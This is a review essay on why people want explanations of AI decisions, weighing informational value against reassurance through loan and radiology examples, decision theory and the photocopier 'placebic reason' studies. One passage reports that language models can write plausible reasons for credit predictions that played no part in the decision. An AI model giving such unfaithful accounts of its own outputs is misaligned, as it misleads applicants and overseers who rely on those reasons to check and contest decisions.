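# Whether people value explanations of AI decisions for their information or for reassurance

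## What it means to value an explanation of a model's decision

Banks use AI models to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to repay. Suppose a model labels an applicant "high risk", and the line "two-year employment gap" appears beneath the label. That line is an explanation, in the broad sense of any statement, score, highlight or example that someone offers as the reason for a model's output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests such explanations, have mostly assumed that people want them, but it is less clear why people do. An explanation may contain information they can use, or it may only make them more comfortable with a system whose workings they cannot see.

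The loan officer and the applicant both read the line. The officer must decide whether to follow the label. If she knows that the applicant spent those two years finishing a degree, she may judge that the model is wrong about the gap and approve the loan, and the line is then worth whatever the avoided mistake would have cost. The applicant cannot overrule anyone, but he can correct a wrong date, ask for a review or apply again later. Even if the officer always follows the label and the applicant can do nothing about his past, both might still prefer the line to a bare "high risk", and they would then value it for something other than help with a decision.

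### Black boxes and the main kinds of explanation

Someone who reads about why a black-box model made a decision cannot check the explanation against the model. A black box is a model whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) describe users as seeing the output and guessing at the mechanism. Experts often cannot follow deep learning models either. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) point out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* that even a decision tree, normally among the easier models to read, becomes hard to interpret once it has too many branches.

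Developers therefore produce explanations separately, in a few standard forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. In a worked example from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), the SHAP values for a refused applicant are −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an income of $28,000, −0.15 for a debt of $10,000 and +0.10 for length of employment. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages how far the prediction moves when a feature enters the model, over every order in which the features could enter, so the scores add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the model's average prediction. LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one case and uses the simple model's weights as scores. *Trade-offs in Financial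 AI* (2026) describes both as tools that lenders use or have tried, and notes doubts about LIME's stability. When the bank prints only the largest negative item from such a list, the reader sees "two-year employment gap" but not how much it counted or how close the next item came.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, such as "with a gap of under one year, the model would have labelled you low risk". Binns and colleagues, who call this style "sensitivity", asked 19 people in a laboratory to think aloud about invented cases involving loans, insurance and promotions. One participant approved of a loan refusal that stated how much more income the applicant would have needed. Explanation by similar example cites a past case, such as an earlier applicant with a 22-month gap who defaulted. A participant objected that one person's poor performance does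 not show that another will perform poorly. The study also used group statistics, such as the share of women whose accounts a bank had frozen, and one participant complained that these gave "no information you can do anything with".

The remaining form is a written reason in ordinary sentences, which large language models now produce easily. In the *Three-Level Framework* example, a language model turns the SHAP values into a short paragraph that names the credit score as the main factor. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the model replies that an income of around $50,000 might bring its contribution close to zero or above, but that the outcome would still depend on other factors. This reply resembles a counterfactual but, unlike one, doesn't specify whether the decision would change.

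A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, whether or not it sounds plausible. A language model can easily write a plausible reason that had no part in the decision, so *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a language model's reasons for its own credit predictions as unverified claims and checks them against SHAP. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that language models should put auditable attributions into words, not replace them. Faithfulness is an imperfect standard, since many methods, as Dodge and colleagues note, teach people something about a model without representing it exactly. Still, an unfaithful reason can reassure an applicant as well as a faithful one can, even though he cannot learn from it why the model marked him down.

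### Three motives for wanting information

Sharot and Sunstein (2020), in *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, propose that people judge the value of any information by estimating how it will affect their actions, feelings and thinking, then combining the estimates. Information has instrumental utility if it helps a person act better, hedonic utility if knowing feels better than not knowing, and cognitive utility if it improves the person's understanding of the world. Any of the three can be negative, which gives the person a reason to avoid the information.

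In *Would You Want to Know?*, Sharot and Sunstein illustrate this with a family story. Doctors told Sunstein's mother that her husband had a fatal brain tumour, and she decided not to tell him. The news would have made him miserable. It could not have led to any treatment, and she may have thought it would add little to his understanding of himself and the world.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the theory in five studies with 543 participants. In the first, people imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits and said how much they wanted to see each rating. They then judged how useful each rating would be, how they would feel if they knew it and if they didn't, and how often they thought about the trait. Among the 80 people whose data were analysed, all three measures predicted the wish to know, with similar weights (0.114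 for usefulness, 0.123 for feeling and 0.091 for frequency of thought). A model with all three fitted the answers better than thirteen alternatives. Usefulness was the main motive for 20 percent of people, feeling for 27.5 percent and frequency of thought for about 26 percent, while the rest had no clear main motive. People may also differ in what they value in explanations of AI decisions, but this is an extrapolation, because the studies concerned personal traits, finance and health.

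In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) apply the three motives to AI. A user with an instrumental motive considers whether an explanation will help her decide or act. The hedonic motive concerns how knowing will make her feel, and the cognitive motive concerns whether the explanation fits what she already knows. They use these motives to account for why some people skip explanations. A user may skip a note on a financial assistant's limitations because reading it would make her anxious, or ignore explanations altogether because the system is usually right. This is a position paper with no data of its own, so it offers hypotheses about explanations but doesn't test them.

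The scheme does show that the contrast between information and reassurance leaves out understanding for its own sake. An applicant who never intends to borrow again may still want to know how the bank's model treats gaps in employment. Only an explanation with the right content can give him that understanding, so it counts here as part of an explanation's informational value, together with the explanation's use in decisions. Understanding and usefulness are often hard to separate. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to form a stable model of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control.

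Feeling that one understands a decision is different from understanding it. Beretta and Rinzivillo point out that explanations make people feel they understand more, and that people then mistake this feeling for an ability to intervene. If any text at all would have produced the feeling, it counts as reassurance.

### Reassurance through content and reassurance from any reason

Reassurance is a reduction in unease about a model, and it can come about in two ways. The applicant may read "two-year employment gap" and conclude that the model did not use his race. His relief then depends on what the explanation says, and he might have felt worse if it had named his neighbourhood. Alternatively, he may feel better because the bank gave him a reason at all, in which case "because the algorithm calculated it" would have reassured him just as much. Researchers use the term "placebic explanation"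 for text that has the form of a reason but tells the reader nothing new.

Dodge and colleagues give a clear example of an explanation reassuring people through its content. They showed 160 online workers predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend, each with an explanation, and asked how fair the software had been. One participant, who saw how much each feature weighed in a model corrected for racial bias, called it fair "because it doesn't discriminate by race". Counterfactual explanations could make the software seem more or less fair, depending on their content. One participant thought a counterfactual based on the absence of earlier offences was so basic that it had to be fair. When the explanation stated that the prediction would have changed had the defendant been white, only people who already objected to the use of race rated the software as less fair. Every participant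 saw a real explanation, so the study did not test how much an empty one would have reassured them.

The content of an explanation can also give misplaced reassurance, even when it is accurate. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people predict loan repayment with help from a deliberately biased model, which predicted repayment about two thirds as often for women as for men. For some participants, the model's features did not include gender, but the bias operated through the applicant's university, since some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations correctly listed each feature's influence, so they could have reassured these participants that the model did not use gender, even though it was biased against women. The explanations did not significantly change how fair participants thought the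 model was. Fairness ratings fell when the researchers disclosed both the bias and which universities were associated with which gender.

An explanation can reassure people because of its content or simply because they were given a reason, whatever it was. Only the second kind of reassurance competes with the view that people value explanations as information. Someone who is reassured to learn that the model did not use their race has gained information, and would lose that comfort if the content were different. Sharot and Sunstein's hedonic motive best fits reassurance from content, because it concerns how people expect to feel about what they will find out. For example, a student may want to see her mark because she thinks she did well. Reassurance from simply being given a reason requires no such expectation.

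Many studies don't show whether people value explanations for their information or for reassurance. In a loan-approval experiment, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that average trust rose from 2.98 without an explanation to 3.51 with a basic one and 4.22 with an interactive one. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 participants, found that trust rose by similar amounts whether the explanations were pictures, rules or sentences. Both results fit equally well with people learning something from the explanations and with people liking to have one.

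### Trust, satisfaction, acceptance and appropriate reliance

The studies also differ in what they count as a good result. Satisfaction is a person's rating of the explanation itself. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) measured it with an eight-item scale that includes "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works". Trust is a person's stated confidence in the model, usually also measured with a questionnaire. In the same study, a technical error removed a trust item that is close to a direct question about reassurance, "The explanation provides security".

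Acceptance is behaviour or consent. The loan officer accepts the model's label by following it in a given case. Researchers measure this by how often people's final decisions agree with the model, or how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing. The applicant accepts by going along with the decision, or by agreeing that the bank may use the model at all.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this. In most of them, people made a decision alone and then decided again after seeing the model's advice. Researchers can then compute two scores. The first is how often people switched to the model's answer when they were initially wrong and the model was right. The second is how often people kept their answer when they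 were initially right and the model was wrong. Someone who always follows the model gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

How often people accept a model's decisions does not show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose the officer reviews ten applications and the model labels seven correctly. She follows it eight times without explanations and ten times with them. The same rise in acceptance lowers her correct decisions from nine to seven if the two labels she used to override were wrong, but raises them from five to seven if those labels were right.

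Stated trust is a weak guide even to whether people accept an AI system's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated readiness to rely on a system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425, or about 18 percent of the variation). People may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and they may have to rely on one they distrust, as Raees and Papangelis observe. People may also want explanations but behave no differently when they get them. Binns and colleagues cite a study of news recommendations in which users asked for reasons but opened no more articles after receiving them. Yet questionnaires are much more common than measures of behaviour, at least in medicine, where *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that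 measured trust and two that measured reliance.

Explanations can make people's ratings of a model more accurate but their decisions more biased. When Goyal and colleagues' model used gender explicitly, participants who saw explanations were better at recognising that it was unfair, but they also predicted repayment for fewer women than participants who saw none. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that the explanations helped counter the bias.

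## The view that explanations are valued as information

On the informational view, people want to know why a model made a decision because they can use the answer. A loan officer may use it to predict repayment, an applicant to correct or contest a refusal, and someone who works with the model every day to learn where it tends to go wrong. If this view is right, people should care about an explanation's content and place little value on an uninformative one such as "because the algorithm calculated it". They should also want an explanation more when they can use it.

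The information people find useful in an explanation depends on their role. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) suggests that loan officers, doctors and judges mainly want to decide the case in front of them correctly. Loan applicants and defendants may care more about how the model decides, and especially about whether it has made a mistake, because they want to know how to appeal. Developers look for the model's errors in order to fix them, and auditors check whether the model complies with the law. This scheme is conceptual and isn't based on a survey of applicants or auditors, but an explanation that contained no information would serve none of these purposes.

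### When people ask why

Psychological research on what makes people curious about explanations in general mostly favours the informational view. In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), participants read "why" questions from internet forums, such as why food turns black when it burns, and rated how curious they were about each answer. The strongest and most consistent predictors of their curiosity were how much they expected to learn and how useful they expected the answer to be. The predictors fell into three clusters, which concerned learning about the thing in question, using the answer in other cases and future situations, and how the thing fitted what the person already knew. Curiosity about plain facts did not show the same consistent pattern.

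Surprise and novelty also prompt people to ask why, but Liquin and Lombrozo (2024), in *Breaking down (and moving beyond) novelty as a trigger of curiosity*, argue that there is stronger evidence that people ask when there are signs they could learn something useful. *Explanation-seeking curiosity in childhood* lists surprise, a knowledgeable adult's question and the expectation of gaining information among the triggers of children's "why" questions. Young children also prefer to learn from people whose explanations are not circular, which suggests that an answer does not satisfy them just because it is phrased as a reason.

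People are worse at judging how much they have learned from an explanation once they have it. In one experiment, psychologists gave participants a fake assessment that supposedly identified which explanations would teach them the most, then labeled the explanations at random. Participants thought they had learned more from the explanations labeled "high" and found them more satisfying. In related studies, satisfaction closely followed how much people thought they had learned, but was only modestly and inconsistently related to their scores on tests of learning.

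This complicates the informational view but does not refute it, because people who seek explanations in order to learn may still accept one that taught them nothing if they misjudge how much they learned. Most of this research also concerns everyday and scientific questions that participants saw online, with nothing at stake. A refused applicant has more reason to be curious, and perhaps also to want comfort.

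### The value of a signal

Decision theory makes the informational view precise in terms of a state, an action, a utility and a signal. The state is the relevant fact that the decision-maker cannot yet observe, such as whether the applicant will repay. The action is her choice, here a prediction of repayment or default. The utility is her payoff for each combination of action and state, here a $1 bonus for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. A signal is anything she observes that may be related to the state, including the model's label, the application form and the explanation.

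Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure what a signal is worth by imagining an ideal reasoner. This reasoner knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates her probabilities correctly and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. If *V* is the signal, *a* the action, *s* the state and *u* the utility, the best expected utility she can reach is

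R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

The inner part gives the expected utility of each action once she has seen a particular signal value. She chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and the outer average runs over all the signal's possible values. With no signal she must choose one action for every case, so her best expected utility is R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. The value of the signal is the difference, R(V) − R(∅). For an ideal reasoner this is never negative, since she can always ignore the signal.

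The officer usually has other signals, such as the label, by the time an explanation arrives. The explanation's value is what it adds to them, R(V, Z) − R(V), where *Z* is the explanation. A placebic explanation has zero value by this measure. If the bank prints "because the algorithm calculated it" under every label, the sentence is the same for applicants who will repay and applicants who won't, so it cannot change the officer's probabilities or choices.

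### A worked example with a loan

Suppose an employment gap is the reason for half of the model's "high risk" labels, and other factors explain the rest. The officer sees the label but not the reason for it. Applicants with this label have a 0.3 probability of repayment whatever the reason, so she predicts default and is right 70 percent of the time. If she learns that the reason was an employment gap, the probability is still 0.3, so her prediction doesn't change. The explanation is accurate and specific, but it has no value to her as information.

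Now suppose the officer has read in a private note, which the model never received, that this applicant's gap was harmless because he was finishing a degree. For such applicants, the probability of repayment is 0.8 if the gap drove the label and 0.3 if something else did. The two cases are equally common, so without the explanation she averages the probabilities to 0.55, predicts repayment, and is right 55 percent of the time. With the explanation, she predicts repayment when the gap drove the label and is right 80 percent of the time. Otherwise, she predicts default and is right 70 percent of the time. The explanation therefore raises her overall accuracy by 20 percentage points, to 75 percent, and is worth 20 cents of the $1 bonus. An experiment by Chan on optional explanations has the same structure.

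The two sets of figures are compatible if harmless gaps are uncommon. Suppose one in five of the gap-driven labels belongs to someone with a harmless gap, and these people repay with probability 0.8. If the others repay with probability 0.175, the average is 0.3. An officer without the note cannot tell the two groups apart.

The explanation's value also depends on whether the note is strong enough to change the officer's prediction. If the note raised the probability of repayment in the gap-driven cases only to 0.45, she would predict default whatever the explanation, so the explanation would again be worth nothing. It would be worth 10 cents at a probability of 0.6 and 20 cents at 0.7 or above. The value stops rising at 0.7 because stronger evidence then improves her accuracy equally with and without the explanation.

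The note and the explanation are economic complements, since each makes the other more valuable. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove that the value of an AI signal to someone who already has information can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards. In their example, a doctor treats a rare disease only if its probability is above a certain threshold. Her own observations might not reach the threshold, and neither might the AI's output, but the two together could. A signal that repeats what she already knows, however, adds almost nothing. The value of an explanation therefore depends on what its reader already knows.

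### Potential value and actual value

An ideal reasoner decides at least as well on average as anyone with the same information, and real people often decide worse, so decision theorists distinguish three measures of an explanation's value. The theoretical value compares an ideal reasoner who has all the information about a case, including the explanation, with one who knows only the overall frequencies. It is the most a reader could gain if she already decided as well as those frequencies allow, but a reader who starts out deciding worse can gain more. The human-complementary value compares the same fully informed reasoner with one who sees the decisions people make unaided, and so measures the value of the information those people left unused. Some of that information may be in the explanation itself, and the rest in inputs that the explanation could help them use. The behavioural value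 is the difference in how well real people decide with and without the explanation.

In the loan example, the explanation could raise the accuracy of officers with the note by 20 points. If half of them ignore the explanation and keep predicting repayment every time, their average accuracy rises from 55 to 65 percent, so the behavioural value is only 10 points. The value would be negative if enough of them misread the explanation and predicted default when the gap was the driver.

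In a fuller example from radiology, a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and a model's risk score and decides whether to order a biopsy. Her utility is 1 if she orders one for a patient with the disease, 0 if she orders one for a healthy patient, and ε, a value between 0 and 1, if she doesn't order one. Ordering the biopsy is best when the probability of disease exceeds ε. If ε is 0.2, an explanation that raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.15 has no value, however much she learns from it, because she still wouldn't order the biopsy. An explanation that raises it to 0.3 would change her decision.

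Researchers estimated these quantities for heart disease, using blood tests as the true answer and a simple rule to infer doctors' decisions from their written reports. They found that the images contained much information beyond those decisions, worth about 0.12 on the utility scale. LIME, SHAP and similar-case explanations added little to the decisions by themselves. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on whether an explanation could help a doctor see more in the image. The researchers did not show the explanations to doctors, so the behavioural value remains unknown. For the same collection of X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that each of five models had information that the radiologists' reports lacked, and vice versa. This is the situation of the loan officer with her note, although it concerns the models' predictions, not explanations of them.

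A positive behavioural value does not prove that people used an explanation's content. Researchers who reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that highlighting the words the model weighted most heavily raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

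The same theory has a consequence that seems to count against the informational view. Suppose that the officer has every input *x* that the model used, along with its prediction *ŷ*, and that a fixed procedure computes the explanation *z* from these. If she also knows the model and the procedure, she can work out *z* before anyone shows it to her. Seeing it cannot change the probability that she assigns to repayment:

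P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

If her probabilities stay the same, her best action and expected utility do too, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ) and the explanation has no value.

Randomness in the explanation does not change the result. LIME tests the model on artificial cases it generates at random, so its scores can vary between runs, but this variation is unrelated to whether the applicant repays. In the terms of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, such an explanation is a "garbling" of the signals it comes from. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) states the relevant part of the theorem, that adding noise to a signal cannot raise expected utility in any decision problem. A private note doesn't help either, because an ideal reasoner with the note, all the inputs and the model would already know whether the gap drove the label.

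Chen and colleagues prove a related result about people who know nothing about the subject. Once such a person has seen the prediction, an explanation that comes only from the model cannot help her find the right answer or recognise the model's errors. The proof assumes that the model has already made the best prediction it can. They imagine an alien sorting news articles without understanding any human language. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sport. It cannot judge whether the association is sensible, so it can do no better than follow the model.

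A person who understands English can make that judgement, and a developer who knows the correct labels can use the highlighted word to find out why the model failed. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that help. One is knowing which inputs are relevant, such as that the name of a city should not matter when judging whether a review is fake. The other is knowing how an input should affect the answer, such as that more education should not make someone more likely to reoffend. The officer's note gives her the second kind of knowledge about one applicant.

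### How real people differ from the ideal reasoner

The proof assumes that the reader sees all the inputs, knows the model and can compute the explanation from them. Loan officers rarely meet all three conditions, and an explanation can be useful to them when any one fails.

Sometimes people have all the relevant data but can't do the computation needed to use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) compares this to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. By the usual mathematical definition, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are useless to everyone else until they are decrypted, and in this sense computation can "create usable information". *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that processing creates no new information and only makes existing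 information easier to use. An officer might likewise have the full application and the model's code but be unable to find out which of several hundred inputs mattered most until SHAP computes this for her.

In other cases the officer doesn't know the model. She can read the whole form, including the two-year gap, but the bank's supplier keeps the model secret, so she can't calculate how much the gap counted. The explanation then gives her new information about the model. She also may not see every input. If she receives only the label, she also learns from the explanation that the applicant has a two-year employment gap.

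The loan example relies on missing information of these last two kinds. The officer cannot tell what drove the label because she lacks the model, some of its inputs or both, and the figures are the same in each case. She calculates correctly, working out the 0.55 and choosing the best action every time. An officer who had the form and the model but could not do the computation would gain the same 20 cents, but the explanation would then be making up for her limited ability to calculate rather than for missing information. The note makes the driver relevant to repayment, but the explanation has value only because the officer in the example couldn't have worked out the driver herself.

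Limited reasoning can also make information harmful. Amin and colleagues study people who treat an AI recommendation as independent of their own evidence when both rest on the same facts. An officer who has already marked an applicant down for the gap may see "high risk" and mark him down again, without realising that the label reflects the same gap. In their model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of the new information minus a penalty for such mistakes, and the penalty can exceed that value. The model covers recommendations, not explanations. An explanation could reduce the double counting if the officer noticed that the label rested on something she had already considered, but it could increase it if she took the explanation as further evidence.

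### Whether people use the content

Experiments show that people respond to the content of explanations when they know something about the subject. Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to predict whether a person earned more or less than $50,000 from two facts, age and education. For each prediction, participants also saw an invented model output and a note of which fact had mattered more. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the facts "feature A" and "feature B", which left them with little knowledge of their own to compare with the model's output. These participants agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who saw the real names.

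A second comparison used cases with the same profiles and predictions but different explanations. It covered the 70 participants who believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. They agreed with the model 91 percent of the time when the explanation fitted these beliefs and 84 percent when it did not. Since only the content of the explanation differed, simply being given a reason cannot account for the gap. But the effect is modest, and agreement measures only whether participants accepted the predictions. Because those predictions were invented, the study could not show that anyone made better decisions.

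Guo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 421 participants who estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised each estimate after seeing a model's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the six facts about each house, the year of its last remodelling and a rating of its materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One of the models used all six facts, so its predictions contained information that people could not easily extract themselves. Some participants saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and others saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts that added the most information beyond what people's own guesses already contained. The researchers chose these highlights using guesses they had collected earlier from other people.

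The prediction alone reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP values made no real difference (5.88 points), but adding the highlights increased the reduction to 6.94 points. This fits the informational view's prediction, since the explanation helped when it directed people to information they lacked. However, the gain was only about one percentage point, and the researchers had designed the task so that the model would have information that people lacked. It is far from certain that explanations help as much in ordinary use, where, according to a meta-analysis cited by Guo and colleagues, people working with AI do worse on average than whichever of the two does better alone.

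### Understanding that changes no decision

Under the decision-theoretic account, understanding has no value unless it affects what a person does. The formula therefore gives the explanation zero value for the applicant who will never borrow again, however much he wants it. Yet the people who were curious about why food turns black when it burns presumably did not all plan to change how they cooked.

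Defenders of the account can reply that it should include decisions the person might face later. The applicant may refinance after all, advise his daughter on her first loan or vote on how banks may use AI. People seldom know which decisions they will face, and their curiosity seems to reflect this, since expected use in other cases and future situations was one of the three clusters in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*. Blackwell's theorem supports the reply because it holds for every decision problem, so a person who doesn't yet know what she will have to decide has a reason to prefer the more informative of two signals.

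The state can also be a fact about the model rather than about repayment. An auditor wants to know whether a model is biased, her action is to name the bias, and she succeeds if she is right. The applicant could likewise ask whether the bank would have accepted him without the gap. Even the alien can benefit from an explanation here, since Chen and colleagues also prove that explanations can improve people's grasp of how a model behaves when they have no knowledge of the subject.

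With this reply, if nothing further depends on the applicant's answer, the theory has to assume that he values being right about the model for its own sake, so it no longer explains why he wants the explanation. One could as easily add a utility for feeling calm, and then every explanation that people liked would count as valuable. The account stays informational only if the added utility depends on whether the person's beliefs are correct. An applicant who has learned something about the model from "two-year employment gap" should be better than before at predicting which of two other applicants it would label "high risk". Someone who merely feels that he understands the decision would predict no better than he did before reading the line.

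## The view that explanations are valued as reassurance

On the reassurance view, people want a reason for a model's decision mainly because having one makes them less uneasy. If so, they should accept an empty reason, such as "because the algorithm calculated it", about as readily as a real one. They should also want explanations most when they are uneasy about the model, whether or not they can use the information. The best-known evidence comes from a 1970s photocopier experiment.

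### The copying-machine study

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who came to use a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. When someone had put their papers on the machine and was about to pay, an experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which added no information, since that is what a copying machine is for. The rest heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and the favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter and as large if they had fewer.

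Langer and colleagues reasoned that if people thought about what the experimenter said, the empty reason should win no more agreement than no reason. If people instead followed a habitual script of agreeing to any request that came with a reason, the empty reason should work as well as the real one. They expected people to follow the script only for small favours, because a larger request gives them a motive to think.

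| Share who let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour (46 people) | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour (74 people) | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For small favours, the results fitted the script. For large favours, the empty reason had no effect. The real reason seemed to help, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

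In another experiment, Langer and colleagues used written messages, which are closer to a line printed under a credit decision. They sent 40 secretaries a memo containing only an instruction to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who received it as an unsigned request, like most of their memos, returned it. Of the 30 who received a less familiar form, 18 did. No version gave a reason, so this experiment concerns the effect of familiar wording in general.

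### Replications and criticisms

The photocopier result comes from a small sample. When the favour was small, 14 of 15 people agreed after an empty reason and 9 of 15 after none. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, puts this difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. When he pools small and large favours, 37.5 percent agreed without a reason, 50 percent with the empty one and 62.5 percent with the real one. The 12.5-point gap between no reason and the empty one is barely larger than its standard error. The data are also too few to establish that the size of the favour matters. Gelman mainly objects to retellings, including one in a recent business book, that leave out the large favours and conclude that a meaningless reason persuades as well as a good one.

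The psychologist Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment with other reasons in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). She reports that people at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Both are phrased as reasons, so people must have attended to the content. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to replicate the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the original study famous.

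Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication, from 2009. That replication succeeded, with the empty reason raising agreement by 0.67 standard deviations and the real one by 0.69, although its researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Two looser replications found smaller effects of giving reasons. In one, reasons worked slightly better for large favours than for small ones, the reverse of the original pattern.

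Heino and colleagues also ran a trial with Finnish vocational students who had agreed to wear a motion sensor for a week. They randomly assigned the 280 students who opted for daily text reminders to messages with a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", or messages without one. Seven of these students got no messages because of technical problems. The median student wore the sensor for 4,808 minutes with reasons and 4,909 without. The trial ruled out all but small effects, but it is a weak test of the photocopier result because the reasons were vague rather than empty and the students had already agreed to wear the sensor.

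An empty reason may therefore win agreement in some situations where little is at stake, but nobody has shown that it generally does. Agreement also doesn't show that people were reassured, since they may step aside out of habit, and Langer and colleagues didn't measure how anyone felt. They also concede that people may have been thinking about something other than the reason. One possibility, from a news story that Gelman quotes, is that the empty reason worked because it showed that the stranger was at least being considerate.

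### The worry that companies will soothe users

Writers on AI have cited the photocopier study as a warning. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) distinguishes the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a bank tells an applicant why it refused him so that he can challenge the decision, he is both. When a company explains a recommendation so that the user feels comfortable and keeps using the product, the user is the audience but the company benefits. Weller describes the photocopier results and warns that a deployer, the organisation that puts a model into use, might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), which applied the photocopier design to an AI app, credits *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli,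 Knott and colleagues, 2018) with drawing attention to the same danger.

Weller gives only the figures for small favours. A refused loan or a frightening diagnosis is more like the large favours, where an empty reason had no effect. On that evidence, a loan applicant is harder to reassure with an empty explanation than someone choosing a film. The loan officer may also be easier to reassure than the applicant. Langer and colleagues expect behaviour to become more scripted the more often a person repeats an activity, and an officer may be on her fortieth application of the day, even though each decision matters a great deal to the applicant.

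The worry applies even when companies don't intend to deceive anyone. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found that designers most often gave transparency as the purpose of their explanations, followed by helping users make good decisions. But in a number of studies, the designers openly said their goal was to build trust. A designer who measures success only by trust can't detect an empty explanation if it raises people's ratings.

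### The feeling of understanding

An explanation can also comfort people by making them feel that they understand. In 2002, the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that this feeling is no proof of understanding, and psychologists have found that people sometimes feel they understand everyday things when they don't. Rozenblit and Keil called one form of this error the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that their participants believed they knew how things like bicycles and zippers work, but became much less confident when asked to explain them in detail. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) groups this finding with other research on how people misjudge their own learning and defend simplified beliefs against correction.

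Explanations of AI models have a similar effect. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, Chromik and colleagues found that users who had seen supposedly understandable explanations felt they understood the model's behaviour, yet did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports similar preliminary results. Participants who saw Shapley scores, the kind of feature attribution that SHAP produces, overestimated their ability to generalise. They also believed the scores showed them how to get a different outcome, but only counterfactuals and explanations that revealed the model itself significantly improved people's ability to do so. An applicant who learns that his employment gap counted heavily against him may think he knows what to change, but the score doesn't show how short the gap would have to be.

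People may be misled most by the explanations they find easiest to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations that participants rated easiest to understand conveyed their explicit content well but left participants with a poor grasp of what was not specified. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand and not detailed enough, although researchers praise them for their simplicity. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts do but are more likely to feel an illusory satisfaction with them.

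These findings show that people can be content with an explanation that taught them little, but not that they wanted contentment rather than information. A user who overrates an explanation may still have been looking for information. Most of the explanations in these studies also had real content, and people overestimated how much it explained. An empty sentence gives people much less to overestimate, so the illusion of understanding only indirectly supports the claim that any reason will satisfy them.

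### The argument from use

Another argument for the reassurance view works by elimination. Most people who receive an explanation of a model's decision cannot check it, because they cannot see how the model works, and many cannot do anything about the decision either. According to this argument, if they still want the explanation, they must want it for some reason other than its use, and comfort is the obvious candidate.

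Even experts have trouble with the standard explanations. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers asked experts to assess explanations against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some called a SHAP plot "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought it might mislead people. A typical borrower would probably find such a plot no easier to use.

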